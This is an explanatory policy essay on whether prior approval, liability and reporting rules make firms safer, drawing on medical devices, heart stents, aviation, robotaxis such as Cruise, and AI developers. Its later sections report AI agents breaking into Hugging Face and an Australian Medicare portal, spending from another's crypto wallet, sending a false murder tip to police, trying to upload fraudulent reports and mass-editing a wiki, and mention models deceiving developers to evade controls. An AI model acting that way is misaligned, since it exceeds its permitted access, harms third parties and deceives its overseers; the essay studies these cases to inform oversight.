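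Approval can also protect a firm from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over such devices became less common after the ruling. A firm subject to both approval and liability may therefore feel less pressure from the courts than one subject only to liability.

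### Medical devices released from approval

The best evidence comes from medical devices, because no government has stopped requiring approval for some AI models while still requiring it for comparable ones. Driverless cars don't yet provide good evidence either, since their crash rates aren't comparable between countries. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves one type to a less strictly regulated class while similar types stay where they are. It has also collected injury reports for decades.

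Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied medical devices that moved to a lower level of regulatory control between 1980 and 2015. Some, such as soft contact lenses, went from high to moderate control, and others, such as ventilator tubing, went from moderate to low. Rogers compared each group with similar devices that didn't move and with ones that moved only later.

| | From high to moderate control | From moderate to low control |
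|---|---|---|
| **What firms no longer needed** | Full approval, generally with clinical evidence (about $75 million on average) | Clearance, by showing that the device resembles an existing one (about $24 million and a ten-month delay) |
| **Device types** | 12 | 56 |
| **New patents** | Up by at least 140% | Up by about 62%, an uncertain estimate |
| **Reports of serious harm** | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down by 61–71%, deaths probably down too |
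| **Protection from lawsuits** | Kept | Lost |

The last row probably explains the one above it. In the 1990s, a maker whose device had FDA clearance could often use the clearance as a defence in court, but lost that defence when the FDA stopped requiring clearance. Rogers found that device types then became roughly twice as likely to attract a patent that mentioned safety.

Large firms have the money to pay damages, so they should have improved most if fear of damages was the cause, and they did. Small firms improved less, and a sharply higher share of the claims against them ended in bankruptcy. Rogers also looked at devices that the FDA deregulated in 2015, after their makers had already lost the legal defence. The devices' safety did not change, which suggests that competition and new designs weren't enough to explain the earlier improvement.

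*Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, by the Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler, raises a serious doubt about an earlier version of the study. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, shortly before many of the devices were deregulated. Earlier counts were low and incomplete, so the similar trends in the two groups of devices before deregulation mean less. In the 2025 version, Rogers also measures serious injuries as a share of all reports and, for 15 device types, per medical procedure, and reaches the same conclusion. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the database explains the result, but doesn't rule it out.

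The FDA also chose the devices because they had caused few problems, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it stopped reviewing artificial hearts. Rogers finds that deregulation worked better for older types of device, whose faults doctors and engineers already understood. By his estimate, moving a device from high to moderate control stopped adding risk once its type was about 30 years old, and moving it from moderate to low control stopped adding risk at about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted through scattered results. Chatbots have been widely used for about four years. Software changes faster than devices like ventilator tubing, but developers are still discovering how their models fail, and testing before release adds most at that stage.

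Rogers suggests compulsory insurance for small firms. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it could charge careless firms more and insist on maintenance or incident reports. A government could then drop the approval requirement earlier than the ages suggested above.

### Heart stents in Europe and America

Stents, the tubes that hold arteries open, show the value of compulsory testing. The FDA required a large randomised trial before a company could sell one. Until the European Union tightened its rules, it often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial with no control group.

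Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the results in a summary for the LSE Business Review. European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it almost a year earlier. But although European makers were free to run large trials, most of them didn't. Companies had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The European trials averaged 280 patients and the American ones 1,313.

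Quality varied a lot between stents, so the trials gave doctors useful information. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) built a model that weighs this information against the harm from delay and from having fewer products. They could not distinguish the American level of testing from the best possible one. Making European trials at least 16 to 17 months longer would have raised the benefit to patients and firms by 3 to 7%. Europe also relied on American evidence, and Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off if the United States had tested as little as Europe did.

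These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how doctors choose stents, and they measure economic benefit rather than injuries, but they are compatible with Rogers' results. Ventilator tubing is simple, and when it fails, the cause is often easy to see. A patient with a slightly inferior stent who has a heart attack two years later would struggle to prove that a better stent would have prevented it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the manufacturer little reason to make a safer one. Only a large trial would reveal the difference between the stents.

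Grennan and Town also estimate that without any testing the European market for stents would shrink substantially, because doctors wouldn't trust the products. So approval can increase demand for a product as well as delay its sale.

### When lawsuits reach the supplier

Lawsuits can also stop useful products without making anything safer. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had the money to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers earned little from selling implant materials, and many stopped selling them to makers of all kinds of implants.

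In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied all implants except those in the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for these other implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. Foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, were less affected. Congress exempted suppliers of materials from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents began to recover gradually four or five years later.

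Galasso and Luo point out that AI could produce the same pattern. A few large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small firms, some of which would go bankrupt if a court held them responsible for serious harm. Injured people would then sue the supplier. A model developer in DuPont's position might refuse to serve hospitals or spend more on making its model reliable there. DuPont made a standard material and could do little about the design of a jaw joint, but a developer can change its model, so more safety spending is more likely in AI than it was in polymers.

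Lawsuits against the makers themselves did less damage. In their later study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing mass lawsuits over one kind of device became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that kind while the litigation lasted, which was seven years on average. Applications recovered afterwards, and applications for other kinds of device weren't affected. The devices companies introduced during and after the lawsuits caused fewer deaths and injuries than earlier ones, but some patients had to wait years for them.

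### What managers say they would do

The nearest thing to an experiment on AI is a survey of more than a thousand American managers. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Lee, Larsen, Webb and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups information about different kinds of AI regulation, including a general AI law, rules from the agency that regulates the manager's industry, and existing law. A control group got none.

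Managers who had read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, and planned to use AI less. They would spend more of their budget on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on buying AI software and training their employees to use it.

Because the researchers assigned the information at random, it probably did cause the difference in answers. But the managers reported only what they intended to do, and most of them were probably buying AI rather than developing it. They also answered years before chatbots became ordinary office tools, when a firm lost little by giving up AI. The budget answers don't show whether the extra money would have made anything safer, because a "strategy" could mean engineers testing a system for bias or consultants writing a policy.

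### Grading the AI developers

Chinese companies need approval to launch a chatbot, but they do worse than American ones in comparisons of safety practices. If approval made developers invest more in safety, Chinese companies should do better. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

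| Developer | Home | Overall grade, July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | EU code of practice, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | US | C+ (2.66) | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | US | C (2.28) | Signed |
| **Google DeepMind** | US-owned, based in London | C (2.01) | Signed (Google) |
| **Meta** | US | D+ (1.32) | Refused |
| **Z.ai** | China | D- (0.88) | Not a signatory |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | China | D- (0.87) | Not a signatory |
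| **xAI** | US | F (0.65) | Signed the safety chapter only |
| **DeepSeek** | China | F (0.47) | Not a signatory |
| **Mistral** | France | F (0.33) | Signed |

Five of the nine companies are American, including the top four. If grades had nothing to do with nationality, that would happen about 4% of the time. So grades are probably connected to country, but the law needn't be the reason. The leading American companies are richer, and Anthropic and OpenAI both presented themselves as safety-minded from the start.

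Differences among American companies are also larger than the average gap between the United States and China. Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. In the previous edition, seven months earlier, xAI had ranked fourth. With so few developers, a change of management at one company can alter its country's position. Europe ranks last based only on Mistral's score.

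The index also measures some kinds of safety work better than others. The experts relied on public documents and a voluntary survey of companies, and ten of the 37 indicators concern how much a company shares, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing gets a poor grade. This matters most for China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had published safety results that matched the model, and nine of those had them by launch. The rest may have been tested privately, and any that needed registration must have gone through an official test. SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so its figure has no American equivalent.

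The low grades partly reflect what Chinese officials test for. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes regulators who concentrate on political and other forbidden content, and laboratories that generally treat safety as a matter of following the rules. Misuse for biological or chemical weapons gets little attention, and loss of human control over AI even less. Developers argued that American limits on chip sales leave them with less computing power for testing. They want the limits lifted, so their claim should be treated with some caution, but testing does use the same scarce chips as training.

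The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the three Chinese companies owed their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, not their own safety leadership. They described deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity". If the reviewers are right, the need for approval raised the companies' standards to what officials ask for and gave them little reason to go further.

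This may be changing. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in September that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gave the results of tests that Concordia AI had designed and run. DeepSeek paid for the tests but couldn't change the findings. This went beyond what Chinese registration requires, and DeepSeek had failed the index four months earlier. If "0813" is the model's release date, though, the assessment appeared 15 weeks after launch, while an approval system would have required it before launch.

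AI safety research is growing in China too, but much of it isn't company investment. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and notes that the research groups are concentrated in universities.

No approval requirement holds American companies to their promises. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to rivals, and this loss is m in the launch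 calculation. An approval rule that bound every developer would remove it. That is perhaps the best argument for requiring approval in AI, but none of the medical device studies tests it.

International promises have worked no better. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that compliance was uneven worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

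### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a voluntary promise and an approval rule. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who must assess severe risks before release and write down how they will control those risks. Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies.

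By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM as well as those in the table. No leading Chinese developer had signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Neither Meta's nor xAI's objection was mainly about the cost of safety testing.

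Signing the code doesn't predict a firm's grade in the index well. Mistral signed the whole code and came last, while Meta refused and came fourth. The experts only had evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce the duties behind the code, so signatories risked little by doing the minimum. A later index might find a closer link.

The AI Act may still have had some effect on Meta. The Future of Life Institute reports that as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks or updated the ones they had. All five are American and work under both sets of rules, so these rules can't explain differences between them. A German or Japanese user of their models gets whatever safety work was done in California or London. For the most capable models, it makes more sense to ask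 which laws a developer must satisfy to sell worldwide than which country it comes from.

### Paperwork and lower risk

Money spent because of a rule may buy a safer product or only the documents to prove compliance. The stent trials produced information that changed which stents doctors used. Firms spent an average of $24 million on each FDA clearance, according to a survey of 204 mostly young companies that may have overcounted, and this produced much less information. Clearance mainly requires a firm to show that its device is similar to an older one, and in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged this insufficient to assure safety. Rogers' evidence suggests that when the FDA dropped the clearance requirement for some devices, larger firms put more effort into safety rather than keeping the savings.

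Writing a risk assessment may reveal a problem, and a court or regulator can later hold a firm to what it wrote. But a document reduces risk only if it can change what the firm releases. The institute's reviewers found a weak link between safety documents and release decisions, even at companies with long safety frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to launch.

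None of these developers publishes a breakdown of its safety spending, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to lawyers and how much to testing and safeguards. Staff numbers wouldn't show the split either, because the same employee may run a dangerous-capability test and fill in the EU's documentation for it.

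## What makes firms disclose incidents or conceal them?

When something goes wrong with a product already on sale, a firm has to decide whether to tell the authorities, tell the public or keep quiet. A firm that was careful about launching won't necessarily be open about failures. One that waited years for a permit may have more to lose by admitting a failure, because the authority can take the permit away. A firm that needed no permit may still fear lawsuits or prosecution.

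We can write this choice in the same way as the earlier ones. Let r be what the firm expects an honest report to cost, q the chance that the authority finds out anyway, and c what the firm would lose if the authority learned that it had kept quiet. A firm that cares only about money reports if

r < q · c

Suppose a permit is worth $100 million and an honest report carries a 20% chance of losing it, so r is $20 million. If the authority discovers a cover-up, the firm loses the permit and pays a $25 million fine, so c is $125 million. The firm then reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 16%. If the authority promises not to punish honest reporters, r might fall to $2 million, and the firm reports at any chance above 1.6%. (All these figures are invented.)

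Harsher penalties for concealment work well if someone else is likely to notice the incident. They do little for near misses, which people outside the firm often don't see. If the chance of outside detection is close to zero, the authority has to ensure that firms lose little by reporting. Aviation has the longest experience with this approach.

### Aviation's bargain with pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

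The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Anyone can file one, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns.

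A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA also gets some protection if the FAA hears about it from someone else. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.

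The immunity is therefore narrow, but it applies where q is lowest. It also gives pilots a selfish reason to report, since a report protects them if a colleague or a radar recording reveals the mistake. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. That number doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and people who fear a penalty have the most reason to report.

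### What prosecution does to reporting

On 31 January 2001, a trainee air traffic controller in Japan mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. A collision-warning device on that aircraft signalled its pilots to climb, but they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their own device's signal and also descended. The aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and one pilot's emergency manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

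Prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor with professional negligence. A Tokyo court acquitted them, but a higher court convicted them in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. According to The Japan Times (2010), they were the first controllers in Japan to be held criminally responsible for a near collision. Their sentences of 12 and 18 months were suspended, but both lost their jobs. An earlier Japan Times article reported that even the judges who voted to convict said the two shouldn't bear sole responsibility.

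The international controllers' federation condemned the ruling, according to FlightGlobal. It argued that courts shouldn't use material from an official safety investigation as evidence in a prosecution, because witnesses would then stop cooperating with investigators.

The near miss had shown that the rules were dangerously unclear about whether pilots should obey the controller or the device. Japan raised this with ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, but ICAO had not settled it by July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed the controller and the other had followed its device. Japan's disclosure did not prevent the collision because the rules had not changed.

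The best-known evidence on how prosecution affects reporting comes from the Netherlands. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon writes that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, linked the case to a 50% drop in reports.

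LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, also says that reports "tumbled", and calls this one of the few documented cases of its kind. The evidence is thin, and it comes from organisations that wanted legal protection for their staff. But the controllers were not punished, so the prospect of a trial may have been enough to deter their colleagues from reporting.

Dutch lawmakers later protected people who report. The state doesn't prosecute people for unintentional violations that it knows about only from their own reports, unless they were grossly negligent. Prosecutors can't use a report as evidence against its author, and they meet the aviation industry four times a year to discuss borderline cases. LVNL says there have been no prosecutions in civil aviation for more than ten years and that its staff now report freely.

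Denmark had similar results from a 2001 law that made reporting compulsory but promised reporters confidentiality and immunity from most penalties. Air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Most of that increase must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of incidents.

Legal protection doesn't entirely remove people's reluctance to report. In a survey of 539 European pilots, a third said they had failed to report safety information or had reported too little of it. In an earlier survey, more than half of Australian pilots said the same. European law protects people who report more explicitly, but we can't tell from the surveys whether that explains the difference.

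Most of these protections are for individuals. A company that reports a defect in its own product has more money at stake than a pilot who reports mishearing an instruction, and the public is less likely to accept immunity for the company.

### American crash reports for automated cars

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The original order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers crashes of driverless cars and cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which the driver must supervise, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies initially had one day after learning of the most serious crashes to report them.

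NHTSA has since changed the order several times. A 2023 amendment gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The version that took effect on 16 June 2025 allows five days for serious crashes too. It no longer requires reports of driverless-car crashes that cause only slight damage, or of crashes in which a Level 2 car had to be towed away but nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag opened and the car didn't hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, argued that the government should have strengthened the programme instead.

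The order raises q, the chance of discovery, because a company can't tell whether the police, a victim or a passer-by will give NHTSA another account of the crash. But a company whose cars transmit data automatically reports more of its crashes than one that relies on customers to call, because it learns about more of them. NHTSA also lets companies keep some details from the public. In 2025, for example, Tesla withheld its descriptions of how its robotaxi crashes had happened, while Waymo published its own.

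California separately requires companies testing under a permit from the DMV, the state's motor vehicle agency, to report within ten days any collision that causes injury or property damage, and the DMV publishes the reports on its website. A company may therefore have to describe the same crash to both a federal agency that didn't license its cars and a state agency that did, which is how the state found out about Cruise.

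### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then its software, which had misjudged the type of collision, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise told journalists that the other driver had caused the crash and that its own car had braked hard, but not that the car had moved again. Its first written report to NHTSA and the update ten days later also left out the dragging.

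Cruise and the DMV disagree about what happened when they met on 3 October. The DMV said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had decided to rely on it to show the dragging instead of mentioning it themselves. The firm found no plan to deceive regulators, but even though it was working for Cruise, it blamed the company's bad leadership and hostile attitude towards them.

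The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and then asked Cruise for the rest of the video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise then dismissed nine other managers and about a quarter of its staff.

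| Authority | Penalty for Cruise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **California DMV** | Suspended its driverless permits | October 2023 |
| **California Public Utilities Commission** | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| **NHTSA** | $1.5 million, and extra reporting duties | September 2024 |
| **US Department of Justice** | $500,000, after Cruise admitted filing a false report | November 2024 |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company on which General Motors had spent around $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The permits' value probably gave Cruise a reason to say as little as possible, especially since the DMV had already made it halve its fleet that August after other accidents. It also meant that California could punish concealment with a penalty Cruise couldn't treat as a routine expense.

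We can't tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been honest. The DMV objected to the car's behavior as well as the missing information, so r may have been high too. To get honest reports, regulators need to treat a company that reports a serious failure noticeably better than one that hides it, and other companies need to be able to see the difference.

### What other countries publish

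Fewer incidents are public in China, Japan and Europe than in the United States. Under China's national rules for road trials, a company must tell the authorities within 24 hours about any crash that causes death, serious injury or severe damage, and then explain the cause once the police have decided who was responsible. But China has no national database where the public can read these reports. Waymo explained its San Francisco stoppage within days, while Baidu still hadn't explained its Wuhan stoppage months later.

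Japan has few driverless vehicles, but it can be open about individual accidents. In October 2023 one of the slow carts in Eiheiji touched a parked bicycle. The service stopped for more than four months, and the public learned that the recognition software had been trained on too few images of bicycles. A company running thousands of cars couldn't survive if every bump closed it for four months, so it would have a strong reason not to report them.

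In Europe, carmakers report mainly to the authority that approved the vehicle. Tesla, for example, sends monthly reports to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and the public sees only RDW's summary. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, much as aviation investigators do.

The United States has a large fleet of driverless cars, a low threshold for reporting crashes and a public database, so a count of published crashes would make American driverless cars look by far the most dangerous, even if they were not. As in Denmark, a rise in reports may only mean that people have started to report.

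### Which laws require AI developers to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim (2025), compares nine existing reporting systems and identifies seven features that distinguish them. These features include who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and how close an event must come to causing harm to be reportable. Current AI laws differ on most of these features.

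| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, most capable general-purpose models** (since August 2025) | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach, 15 for most other harm | AI Office and national authorities | No |
| **EU, high-risk uses** (from December 2027) | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, less for deaths and the gravest cases | National authorities, sometimes the AI Office | No |
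| **California** (since January 2026) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| **New York** (from January 2027) | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office |
| **China** | Illegal content in a generative AI service; major network security incidents | None fixed for content; usually 4 hours for network incidents | Internet regulator and other authorities | No |
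| **South Korea** (since January 2026) | No specific incident; developers of the largest models report how they manage risks | None for incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | No |
| **Japan** | No AI-specific duty | None | None; the government may investigate harmful cases | The government may publish findings |

The EU deadlines for general-purpose models come from the code of practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. For high-risk uses, the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman. Under the 2026 amendments, some of these reports go to the AI Office when the same company makes both the AI system and its underlying model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

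New York gives developers much less time than California to report incidents, although the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports in New York must state, among other things, whether the incident involved a model used only inside the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Members of the public can file reports too, which makes a concealed incident more likely to be discovered. IRMI notes that the state's attorney general enforces the law and private citizens can't sue under it, so a report is less likely to lead directly to a lawsuit.

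Most of these laws deal with harm that has already happened. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only near miss a developer must report is a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

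NASA's aviation reporting programme collects near misses and excludes accidents, because investigators will look into an accident anyway. An AI developer that finds a worrying but harmless failure in its own logs usually has no legal duty to report it, and no promise of leniency if it does.

### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed many incidents that the law probably didn't require them to report. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its AI systems misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

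The longest delays often came before the company knew anything had happened. The four cases OpenAI added in October had all occurred in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone outside learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare data portal** | 19 June | 10 September, by email to the agency | 83 days |
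| **OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet** | 26 June | Mid-October, on OpenAI's website | About 16 weeks |
| **Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website** | 18 July | 7 October, by notice to the police | 81 days |
| **OpenAI's automated grader tries to upload fraudulent reports** | 6 October | By 16 October, on OpenAI's website | 10 days at most |

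In the Medicare case, the agent broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of runs, but the company took at least another 29 days to notify the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses official emails to show that the company wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

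The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long (Fortune, *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long*, 2026). OpenAI said its review had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. A law like California's or New York's would probably not have helped, since nobody was hurt. A short deadline for notifying the owner of a breached system and an agreed address for the notice would have helped.

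The Philadelphia police had a similar complaint about a false homicide tip from Anthropic's AI model. The tip proved harmless because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, two days before the company published its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), although the full gap was closer to three months.

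Anthropic notified every government agency involved in its cases and briefed the White House. Its earlier search for break-ins during cybersecurity tests shows how hard detection can be. The first scan missed some records, and Anthropic found another break-in only in August, because it was collecting records for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million records.

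Companies have also kept incidents quiet. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the company decided not to disclose the incident because it resembled cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers then published it, and OpenAI soon promised a disclosure policy.

Under that policy, which OpenAI announced on 16 September, any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties, which would probably have included the Medicare breach, will take longer. The policy therefore sets no firm deadline for the cases that matter most to outsiders.

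Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was disclosing voluntarily because sharing what it learns is important. OpenAI also had reason to think others would find out. Hugging Face knew about the break-in, researchers had exposed the wiki edits, and 15 American states had demanded that evidence about the break-in be preserved. These pressures raise q and c, so the disclosures don't show how open the companies would be about an incident nobody else could discover.

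METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed accounts, which makes them look worse than developers that have searched less or published nothing.

### Do permits bring problems to light sooner?

Supporters of prior approval can argue that it gives officials better information. An authority sees test results before launch and can make regular reports a condition of the permit, as RDW did with Tesla. It also has a penalty that companies take seriously. NHTSA had to set up crash reporting separately in 2021, after automated cars had been on American roads for years.

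Critics reply that the threat of losing a permit makes companies hide problems, and Cruise and Mitsubishi Motors are good evidence for this. Mitsubishi sold cars under Japan's system of type approval. In 2000, a tip from an insider led transport ministry inspectors to complaints that the company had kept out of its official records. Mitsubishi admitted hiding defects from the ministry for more than 20 years. Officials had approved the cars before sale but learned little from this about how the cars failed afterwards.

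Companies also hide defects where they don't need approval, since fear of lawsuits can keep a company quiet as effectively as fear of losing a permit. In the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars, General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers knew about the fault for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The fault killed at least 124 people, and General Motors paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

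These cases suggest that permits help officials learn about problems only if officials also have other sources of information. In the Cruise case a second agency had the missing information, and in the Mitsubishi case an employee came forward. China's permit freeze after the Wuhan stoppage may weaken this check, because if one company's failure can halt the whole industry, competitors with the same fault also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

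Even where officials learn of incidents sooner, the public may not. Chinese and European authorities receive reports that researchers, customers and competitors can't read, so another company can repeat a mistake that officials already know about, as TWA's crew repeated United's. Japan's inquiries and NHTSA's database are more useful to outsiders, although the inquiries cover few incidents and the reports in the database are uneven.

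A government could keep the permit and make firms less afraid to report near misses by sending the reports to a separate body. California comes closest for AI, because developers report to an emergency agency that doesn't license them, and the attorney general handles penalties. But California doesn't promise leniency to a developer that reports its own mistake, whereas NASA's programme for pilots offers both a separate body and leniency.
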